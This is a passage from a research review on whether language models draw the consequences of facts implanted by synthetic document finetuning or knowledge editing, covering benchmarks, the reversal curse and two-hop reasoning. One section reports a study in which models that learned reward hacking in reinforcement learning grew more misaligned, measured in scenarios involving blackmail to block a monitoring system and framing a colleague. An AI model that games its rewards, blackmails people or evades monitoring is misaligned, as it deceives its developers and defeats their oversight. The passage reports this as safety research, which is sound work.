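In the 3B model, the cake claim rose by 0.53 and the related statements by 0.27. These figures are coherent if the claim makes an average related statement more likely by about 0.51, which is a strong but possible connection. The dwarf planet result is harder to explain, because the claim and the related statements both rose by 0.05. To be coherent, the discovery would have to make a related statement nearly certain when it would otherwise be nearly impossible, and a new dwarf planet wouldn't change school curricula that much. Something other than inference probably caused at least part of the rise in the related statements, though changes this small may also be noise.

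The scores for unrelated statements support the same suspicion. They should have stayed the same, but they changed in the 3B model, so its apparent propagation may include a more general disturbance. The 8B model's rise of 0.16 for the mathematics claim is better evidence of propagation, because its scores for unrelated statements remained largely stable and its scores for the negations fell by even more.

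None of the six cases meets the condition that A and B both start false. The dwarf planet claim started at 0.94 and 0.85. The mathematics claim started at 0.68 in the smaller model. Any competent model should reject that claim, so the score suggests that the probe's scores are only loosely related to probabilities. The cake claim did start low, but its related statements averaged nearly 0.5. That average could come from 20 statements that all scored near 0.5, or from 10 that scored high and 10 that scored low.

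The 8B model's failure with the cake claim is also less clear than it looks. The claim itself scored only 0.47 after training, so by this measure the model still did not accept it. Even so, the claim's score had risen by 0.38, which should have had some effect on the related statements. If the connection were as strong as the 3B model's figures imply, their scores would have risen by about 0.19.

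Related statements with low starting scores also rose the most in the study. These statements are the closest to cases where B starts false, so the result is encouraging for those cases. But a score that is low partly by chance tends to be higher the next time, and a score near the top has little room to rise. The unrelated statements showed no such trend, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

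### Opinions that changed without changing behaviour

Accepting a consequence matters most when it affects what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, compares two ways of changing a model's views and checks whether its behaviour also changes.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. They then asked the models direct political questions and broader questions about their outlook, and gave them a separate task that measured gender bias. The training had less effect on questions further from the training text, but it still influenced the gender bias task. In the other experiment, they used SDF to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiments the models expressed when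 asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results for downstream tasks. The paper's explanation is that training a model on stated preferences changes its actions more readily than training it on facts. That makes sense, because a fact affects what someone does only in combination with something they want. A model could accept that factory farming causes more suffering than it had thought and still suggest a chicken recipe to a user who asks for one. That would be incoherent only if the model also gave animal suffering enough weight to override the request. Programming a smart oven to bake a cake is different, because anyone who wants the cake to bake properly and believes that cakes need 450°F has a reason to set that temperature.

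The two experiments also differ in subject and format, so it is hard to say why only one affected behaviour. Political opinions may have more connections to gender bias than facts about the gig economy have to the tasks chosen for them. Format alone seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations implanted facts about as well as documents did, provided the training included the user's side of the conversation.

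### Approval of reward hacking that did not prevent misalignment

An experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested a consequence for how a model develops during later training. It concerns reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, instead of solving the problem, a model may end a program before any of the tests can fail.

Models can learn to hack during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn to hack this way can also become misaligned in general, for example by cooperating with malicious users or undermining human oversight. They also found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. If the training prompt says that hacking is acceptable in this case, the model still learns to hack but mostly doesn't misbehave elsewhere.

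Jose and Stastny asked whether SDF could have the same effect without that prompt. The premise they used was that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix flaws. If a model believes that, learning to hack should give it no reason to behave badly in other ways. This is a probable consequence, and it matters to anyone who hopes to control how a model responds to training they don't supervise.

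Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents containing 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. One document was an imaginary magazine article from 2035 about how AI companies learned to value systems that find loopholes. The training worked by the usual standards, since the trained model endorsed the premise more often than the original did when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. It also judged actual examples of reward hacking more favourably, including outputs that the researchers presented as its own. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, Jose and Stastny kept unclear answers in the total, so excluding them did not inflate these results.

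The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the models on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told them about two ways to cheat. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then gave each model a misalignment score, which was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

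SDF did not prevent misalignment. The four SDF models that learned to hack had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five models that learned to hack without SDF or an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The p-value for the difference was 0.008, the smallest possible with so few training runs. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to hack. They also reduced misalignment in the SDF models, though one of the two prompts did so unreliably.

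Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning. SDF alone raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without that scenario.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
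| Llama after SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Learning to hack increased misalignment about four times as much in the SDF model. When the researchers repaired the flaws so that hacking was impossible, the same kind of training raised the SDF model's misalignment only to 0.334, so most of its increase came with the hacking. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment, even though the documents presented hacking as good. Reducing the proportion of these documents in the training mix did not lower the misalignment that SDF caused by itself.

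The documents may not have supported the consequence as well as the researchers intended. The magazine article praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them, and contrasts them with systems that exploit loopholes silently. During reinforcement learning, the model earned reward for exploiting loopholes whether or not it reported them. A coherent reader of the article could conclude that the rewarded behaviour was bad. However, the SDF model judged actual examples of such hacking more favourably than the original model did, so it extended the premise to them at least somewhat when asked. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

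### Adding a connection and replacing one

Jose and Stastny ran a second experiment to check that SDF could influence later training at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing a world in which AI systems that hack rewards also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. They compared four models on a set of ethical questions: the original, one trained with SDF only, one with reinforcement learning only and one with both. Only the model trained with both gave substantially more consequentialist reasons.

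This is stronger evidence of propagation than a comparison before and after SDF would be. The documents included examples of consequentialist reasoning, which the model could have learned to imitate. But the model did not change much when trained on the documents alone, and learning to hack alone did not have the effect either. The effect required both the connection from the documents and the hacking that the model learned later. The result differs from propagation in the sense used here, because the documents supplied a link that the model would otherwise have had to know already.

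The researchers explain the two results by the associations the original model already had. It did not strongly associate reward hacking with consequentialism, so SDF could add that association. It probably did associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, having learned to do so from an enormous amount of pretraining text, and SDF could not override this. The researchers cite a study by Li and colleagues that fits the first part of the explanation, in which documents linking certain cheese preferences with pro-American values caused a model trained on one trait to acquire the other.

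The distinction also fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that egregious claims were the least likely to affect downstream tasks. But Jose and Stastny point out that it may be too simple. Their first set of documents also created a new connection, between hacking and helpfulness, and the two sets differed in size, subject and precision. Both experiments used one model and one collection of programming problems, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have succeeded.

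### Why the studies disagree

The methods differ in how much they help the model reach B. Slocum and colleagues' questions are close to the subject of A, and the models write long answers. A question about bakery kitchens may cue the cake claim, and the model can then work out the implications as it writes. The truth probe reads the model's activations for a single statement, without any written reasoning, so it is more likely to detect a change in the model's stored view of B than an ability to derive B when needed. The 8B model's cake results would make sense if training had changed its view of the claim but not its stored views of related matters.

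Reinforcement learning helps even less, because nobody asks the model during training whether hacking is acceptable. Its favourable opinion may therefore never affect what it learns. An inoculation prompt includes that opinion with every problem. The same statement could therefore work in the prompt but fail as an implanted belief, even if the model would agree with it when asked.

Distance from the training text probably matters too. In the ICML study, the effects of political conversations weakened with distance, and the SDF models changed only on directly related questions. Jose and Stastny describe a similar result from Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models on documents about aligned behaviour. The models scored better in situations that resembled the documents, but not in more realistic ones. But distance is hard to measure, and researchers may call one question "related"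 and an equally distant one "unrelated" depending on the result they expect.

The choice of model could explain some of the disagreement, but there is little evidence for this. The 3B model appeared to propagate trained claims more than the 8B model did, which might suggest that larger models keep changes more specific. Yet the strongest results for wider use of trained claims come from a 70B model. Since the studies used different claims, training texts and measures, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing their models.

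Leakage weakens Slocum and colleagues' positive findings, since their universe contexts include potential implications of each claim. But it can't easily explain a negative result, because documents that state B should make B easier to accept. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the documents described AI systems that hack and are trustworthy. The model learned to describe such systems favorably, but still became more misaligned when it learned to hack.

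None of these studies meets all the conditions for a test in which A and B both start false. Slocum and colleagues measured whether models used A, but often with questions that had no false answer to serve as B. The probe study scored individual statements, but most of them did not start out clearly false. The ICML study measured sentiment and behaviour, not whether the model accepted a false claim. Jose and Stastny's training documents stated much of what the model was supposed to conclude. Jose and Stastny's four-way comparison of ethical answers comes closest to isolating the effect of a premise, although the model learned that premise as a behaviour and learned the link between premise and conclusion from its training documents.

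## Whether strict consequences follow when a single fact is edited

Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change one stored fact in a model, comes closer to a test in which A and B both start false. Most of its questions have a short, definite answer, such as a name, and the edit changes which answer is correct. A grader can therefore check B directly, without judging whether a long answer uses A. The drawback is that the premise is usually a single bare sentence.

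### How an edit determines what else must change

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (subject, relation, object), such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*).

Other triples and general rules then determine which further facts should change. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, give a family example. A model holds that Alice's mother is Rose, and an edit gives Alice a new father named Carol. The model also knows that Carol's spouse is Mary. According to one rule, a person's mother is the spouse of their father:

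(x, father, y) and (y, spouse, z) → (x, mother, z).

Here A is the claim that Carol is Alice's father, and B is the claim that Mary is Alice's mother. The rule and Carol's marriage to Mary link A to B. After an ordinary edit, the model names Carol as the father but still names Rose as the mother.

B follows strictly only if the rule has no exceptions, but it has many. For example, Carol may have married Mary long after Alice was born. Even a believer who accepts the rule could keep Rose as the mother by concluding that Carol is married to Rose. The expected answer, Mary, assumes that the believer continues to accept the rule and Carol's marriage to Mary, and stops believing that Rose is the mother.

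Sometimes a rule allows two revisions and gives no reason to prefer either. If an edit makes Ben the brother of Anna, and the rule is that siblings have the same father, then either Anna's father is now Ben's or Ben's father is now Anna's. Dong and colleagues point out that these revisions correspond to different events, such as one family or the other adopting a child, and cannot both be true. Their system can record both and let a user choose, but someone writing a test with one correct answer has to choose in advance.

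### Six kinds of question about one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built from Wikidata. It includes 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, of six kinds. The examples below are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

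| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Apply a rule about the relation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Reach the edited subject through another fact | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
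| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Keep other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep facts that don't depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test for damage, while the other four criteria test for propagation. The example about Prince's mother shows how hard it is to separate the two. Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a rule that a person has the same mother as their new sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's as well. That answer and the one in the example are each coherent, but a model can't give both.

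In their scoring, Cohen and colleagues left out edits that the model had failed to learn and questions that relied on other facts it didn't already know. For example, if an edit gave someone a new parent, they checked that the model could name that parent's children before asking about the person's siblings. A low score therefore can't simply mean that the model failed to learn the edit or lacked those facts.

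In 2023 the researchers tested three editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. ROME rewrites an association in one layer, MEMIT extends this to several layers and many facts, and MEND uses a second network to turn training gradients into edits. Average accuracy across the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%, and the easy criterion of subject aliasing raised these averages. The models did better when the researchers left the weights alone and put the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On logical generalisation for popular subjects, a LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored 57% with the edit in its prompt and 22% after ROME. The model could evidently draw many of the conclusions, but it often didn't after its weights were edited.

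Popular subjects were the hardest. After an edit with ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more related facts.

In a sample of 200 cases where LLaMA failed to give the right consequence after a ROME edit, it gave its old answer only 20.5% of the time. In another 45% it avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and in the rest it gave some other wrong or unrelated answer. The edit had often removed the old answer without producing the right one, so a test that checked only for the old answer would have counted most of these failures as propagation.

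### Chains of facts and inherited properties

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that join two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. Unlike RippleEdits, this benchmark can also edit several facts in one chain. In one case, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in Beijing.

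Zhong and colleagues also tested every fact in a chain separately. After ROME edits, GPT-J could recall all the facts needed for 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the joined questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered only 40.5% of the original questions, even though it could recall every fact in them, so much of the difficulty was in joining facts at all. When the model could write out its reasoning, it scored 39.5% before editing and 19.9% afterwards. It therefore kept about half of its earlier accuracy with written reasoning, but less than a fifth when it answered immediately.

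*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether a model that is edited to put a thing in a new category also gives it that category's properties. If a model comes to classify a cobra as a dog, it should also conclude that cobras bark and play fetch. Barking is not a strict consequence of being a dog, as being a mammal is, because only most dogs bark. The benchmark has 976 category edits and 9,168 multiple-choice questions about properties. Its main measure, consistency, is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly about properties that differ between the old and new categories.

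| Condition | Accepts the new category | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before editing | 3% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on the edit | 98% | 23% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% |
| Edit placed in the prompt | 100% | 47% |
| People told to imagine the edit | not measured | 86% |

Powell and colleagues stress that people were about twice as consistent as the best editing method. But the 19 participants had the premise in front of them, so it is fairer to compare them with the model when it was given the premise in its prompt, and it also did much worse than they did. If a model can't infer a cobra's properties when told that a cobra is a dog, it is unlikely to infer them after an edit. If the prompted score shows what this model can infer, editing could raise its score by up to 33 percentage points. ROME raised it by 29 points and fine-tuning by only 9, although fine-tuning made the model accept the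 new category far more reliably. ROME's result is one of the more encouraging signs that a model can carry an edit through to its consequences, though association between a category and its typical properties could produce some of the same gain.

### Recent scores, and what a zero can mean

Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with their own method, SUIT, on 100 single edits of popular subjects from RippleEdits. SUIT confines an edit to the parts of the activations that matter most for it.

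| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit applied the edit perfectly when the subject was called by another name, but the edited model reached only about a fifth of the conclusions that require a rule. The zeros for Compositionality II are harder to explain. In 2023, MEMIT averaged 39.1% on this criterion with the much older GPT-2, although that average also included less popular subjects. The zeros may reflect real failure, because the model must first identify Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records, and by then it may be too late in the network's computation for the edit to take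 effect. But three methods that differ so much on the other criteria would not normally agree to three decimal places.

The number of questions behind the score matters a great deal here. Popular edits have 3.9 Compositionality II questions each on average, so 100 edits would supply about 390, but filtering may leave far fewer. If a method's true success rate were 5% and the questions were independent, the chance of getting all n of them wrong would be

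0.95ⁿ.

That is 60% for 10 questions, 8% for 50 and less than 0.1% for 150. Park and colleagues report only the averages. A scoring fault could also produce a zero, for instance if the program failed to recognise correct answers. Asking the same questions with the edit in the prompt would help identify the cause. If the model still scored zero, the problem would probably be the questions, the scoring or the model's general ability rather than the edits.

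*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the 100-edit test on models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right, with two ordinary models for comparison. Depending on the condition, between 18 and 99 edits passed the filter that checks whether the model learned them. The scores therefore cover different sets of edits, and the paper warns against comparing them without allowing for this. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses a design that would make a score of zero easier to interpret. It separates questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second, and checks the edited fact, the unedited fact and the joined question individually.

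Later results still favour giving the model the edit as text. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on the same RippleEdits subjects, after verifying that each edit had been applied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weight editors AlphaEdit and ROME scored 0.168 and 0.145, while retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.438. Rankings on this benchmark can depend heavily on the protocol. The paper's own method, INLAY, had appeared to lose to weight editing in an earlier, less rigorous comparison. The paper corrects that conclusion, since INLAY beat every weight editor tested on Qwen in the stricter comparison.

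Weight edits can also change too much. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edited models made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed but also lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect other knowledge, lost the most of these facts, at 71.2%. The 62.5% isn't directly comparable with the much lower 0.210 in Park and colleagues' test, because it pools different kinds of change and comes from a different model. Since the edits also changed so many facts they should have left alone, a new answer to B is weak evidence that the model inferred it from A.

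### Why an edit spreads to the wrong facts

Qin and colleagues, whose edited models answered "Syria" to questions that called for other answers, proposed an explanation for this pattern. They suspected that an edit spreads to facts that depend on similar weights, whether or not those facts follow from it. To measure this, they compared gradients, calculated here for the probability of an answer instead of the training loss. For a fact x with question qₓ and answer aₓ, and a related fact y with question q_y and answer a_y, their measure is

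GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

The cosine is 1 if the same pattern of weight changes would raise both probabilities, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

A standard approximation shows why this should matter. Suppose an edit takes a small step of size η that lowers the probability of the old answer to x. The probability of the old answer to y then changes by about

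−η × |∇P(aₓ | qₓ)| × |∇P(a_y | q_y)| × GradSim(x, y),

where the vertical bars denote the lengths of the gradients. Nothing in this expression depends on whether y follows from x. A high similarity would help dislodge the answer that Leonardo DiCaprio speaks English when an edit makes him Syrian, but it wouldn't by itself put Arabic in its place. This may be why so many of the failures in Cohen and colleagues' sample were new wrong answers. ROME and MEMIT do not take exactly this kind of step, so the formula is only a guide to what they do.

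In tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, Qin and colleagues found that facts were more likely to change correctly after an edit if their gradients were similar to the edited fact's, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Gradient similarity also fitted several odd failures. "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" had very similar gradients, which would explain why an edit that raised "Syria" for the first also raised it for the second. For the question about his language, the gradient for the wrong answer "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In the bilingual model Baichuan, the same fact expressed in English and Chinese had a gradient similarity near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. Slocum and colleagues' SDF models did carry implanted claims across languages, so this limit may be specific to single-fact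 edits or to Baichuan.

The evidence is only correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also form two clusters, probably of successful and unsuccessful edits, and this can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within each cluster. They found no significant correlation on the criteria for preservation and relation specificity.

Huang, Liu and colleagues found a related but more complicated pattern when they measured the distance between facts using the activations that identify each fact in the edited layer. Among facts that should have stayed the same, those closer to the edit were more likely to be damaged. Facts that should have changed were updated most successfully at a moderate distance. If they were very close to the edited fact but needed a different new answer, the two changes could interfere. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a measure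 that may make such patterns easier to study because it takes less compute. It compares the activations for two facts and needs no gradients.

### Adding the consequences by hand

If editing A doesn't change B, one can work out B in advance and train the model on that too. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. Their method, DCT, starts with a statement and prompts the model to write other statements that follow from it or contradict it. From "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", for example, the model might derive that the UK is famous for country music. The method then looks for the most probable set of truth values T that contains no contradictions:

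T* = argmax c(T) × ∏ p(tⱼ | rⱼ).

Here p(tⱼ | rⱼ) is the probability that the model assigns to truth value tⱼ for statement rⱼ, and c(T) is 1 if the truth values are consistent and 0 otherwise. The last step is to fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. This procedure could mark the original statement false, just as a person with consistent beliefs might reject it. For editing, Akyürek and colleagues therefore fix the new fact as true and train the model on it and its implications.

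The method was tested on MQuAKE with Llama 2 7B. In one version, the model first recalled related facts and then combined them with the edit, which produced more new information. The table shows the share of multi-hop questions the model answered correctly.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
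| DCT with direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT with direct and combined implications | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The figures for 10 edits are rough, since each run had only 30 questions. The gains at 100 and 1,000 edits are clearer, but most answers were still wrong. DCT also helped with facts stated the other way round. After training on who celebrities' parents were, a model could name the child of a given parent 2.2% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% with DCT.

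ChainEdit replaces open-ended generation with explicit rules. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same answer as a single relation. For example, the country of a person's birthplace is often the person's nationality. They found 3,120 candidate rules and kept those that a language model judged true or usually true, so some of the consequences are probable rather than logically certain. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program finds the rule that a father's spouse is the mother and prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is". The model answers "Mary", and the program edits both the new father and the new mother into the weights.

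With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, ChainEdit raised logical generalisation on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT does not reliably store several new facts about the same subject. A modified version, MEMIT-Merge, largely fixed this.

The RippleEdits benchmark takes its intermediate facts from Wikidata, so a model that places a university in a different city can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore removed questions whose intermediate facts the model didn't know and repeated the test with MEMIT-Merge. Logical generalisation was 19.5% without ChainEdit and 71.0% with it. Without ChainEdit, stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score only to 33.1%. Missing background facts therefore can't explain most of the failures.

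In both remedies, the model or a program derives B before the weights change, with A available as text, and B then goes into the training data or the list of edits. This is a sensible way to update a model, but it doesn't show that a model trained on A infers B. In a propagation test it would be deliberate leakage, because a correct answer about Alice's mother may show only that the model has learned a second fact.

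The remedies are more informative as controls. ChainEdit's 71.0% shows that the model could supply many of the missing facts and that editing could store the resulting consequences, so the much lower score without ChainEdit is unlikely to be due to questions that no edited model could answer. Dong and colleagues did not design it mainly to improve composition questions, and accuracy on those questions in the same filtered test rose only from 34.6% to 42.8%. Akyürek and colleagues likewise trained on only one layer of implications. To test whether such training teaches a model to infer, researchers could make new edits whose consequences nobody had written out and check whether the model reached those consequences by itself.

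## Why the inference fails inside the network

After a knowledge edit, a model can often state the new fact but not give the answer that follows from combining it with another fact it has stored. Studies of how models combine two stored facts help explain this. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from the MQuAKE benchmark, in which an edit makes the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. Because Latvia's official language is Latvian, the edited model should answer "Latvian" when asked for "the official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". This is a two-hop question, and Latvia is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name. One fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". Another, which had also been trained on reasoning questions, answered "Russian".

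### Two lookups in one pass

A model produces each word of its answer in one pass through its layers, which always run in the same order. To answer "Latvian" immediately, it has to get from Lipnitskaya to Latvia and then from Latvia to Latvian within that pass. It must therefore find Latvia before it reaches the layers that supply Latvia's language.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe how a model can fail to work out who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". If layer 20 stores the fact that John Lennon performed the song and layer 10 stores the fact that he married Yoko Ono, the network identifies Lennon only after it has passed the layer with his marriage, and it can't go back.

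Written reasoning turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. If the model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the name becomes part of the text it reads. The next pass starts at the first layer with the name as an ordinary input, so finding Lennon's wife takes only one lookup.

A test of B with written reasoning therefore measures whether the model can recall A and the link and apply them in turn. A test without written reasoning also requires the model to join them in a single pass, which is hard even when both facts are true. The three models in Shi's main tests, each with seven or eight billion weights, recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts in a set of two-hop questions. But without written reasoning, they correctly answered only 51% to 54% of the full questions, which were about true facts. A model that fully accepted A could miss B about as often, so its score should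 be compared with its score on similar questions before the edit, not with 100%. Even that earlier score may overstate the model's ability to join facts, since Balesni and colleagues note that it may have memorised some of the answers from text that states them.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't always prevent the failure. GPT-J lost about half of its accuracy on MQuAKE after editing, even when it could write out the steps. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao et al.) also found that models struggle to apply fine-tuned knowledge during multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. If a model writes that Lipnitskaya is Russian, it has failed to recall A, and the remaining steps will lead to the old answer.

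### The reversal curse

A language model can fail to make even an inference that only reverses a sentence it was trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description, fail to learn "B is A". They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. When they gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Each description fitted only one person, so the reversed sentence followed from the original without any further knowledge.

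The training loss suggests a reason. When the name comes first, next-word training raises

p(description | name),

but the loss contains no term for p(name | description). Changing the training supports this explanation. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model called GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

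If every document about the false Olympic result put Ed Sheeran's name before the name of the race, a model might say that he won the 100 metres when asked about him, but fail to name him when asked who won it. The varied documents used in SDF probably reduce this problem, because they are likely to state the premise in both orders.

### The two-hop curse and its revision

Balesni and colleagues released the first version of their paper in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and claimed in the subtitle that models trained on two connected facts fail to learn the fact that follows from them. Their conclusion in the revised version is more cautious.

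The main experiment trained models on 693 chains of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked them questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 chains, the researchers also trained the models to answer this combined question, with and without written reasoning, so they could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the two separate facts. With 30 wordings of each question, there were 68,580 training examples.

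All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They did well on 243 new questions that required combining facts when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they couldn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

The order of the layers couldn't explain such a complete failure. If facts were spread evenly through the network, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. The researchers also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the higher ones, and accuracy stayed near zero. Rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

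Models could join invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was new. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts about invented people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about things the model already knew, such as who created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had joined them reliably. Without written reasoning, it scored roughly 20%.

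This version is the closest to a propagation test, because A is new and the model already knew the link. The result suggests that a model can infer B silently but often fails to. It doesn't show what happens when B has to replace an old answer, since the model had no earlier beliefs about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the inference fails because the bridge entity has two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to output "Hay", but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input. The activations that make the network write "Hay" may be unsuitable for looking up facts about her.

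### A new fact in the wrong form

After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models can correctly say that people in his city speak Japanese. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) attributes this to structures that the network learned in pretraining. In this account, some components store the new fact as changes to their weights, while others query those components and process their output. If so, fine-tuning can enable the inference just by storing the fact where the existing structures can use it.

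Where the network stores the fact therefore matters. Feng and colleagues found that a network can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that facts learned in early layers generalise differently from those learned in late layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* identifies two ways for a model to retrieve a fine-tuned fact. The model can add the fact while processing the name of the person it is about, or recall it at the last position, just before answering. Recall at the last position may be enough to state A, but it probably comes too late for another lookup.

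Shi tested this idea by patching, or replacing the activations at one point in the network with activations from elsewhere. Shi recorded the original model's activations for a country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia", and used them to replace the activations at the end of a phrase that described the country without naming it. In unedited models, this helped the second lookup if the activations were inserted by about layer 10 or 12, but not if they were inserted in the late layers. Qwen2.5-7B continued to use the country until layer 24 of 28.

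The fine-tuned models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, but the new entity was mostly missing from the layers where they needed it. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for the description were closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 37% or 38% after it. Patching in the new entity raised the score on joined questions from 21–28% to about 55%, while patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 20%. Shi changed nothing else, so the fine-tuned model could evidently still use the link, and the main fault was in how it had stored A.

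Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = |h − e|² / |e|².

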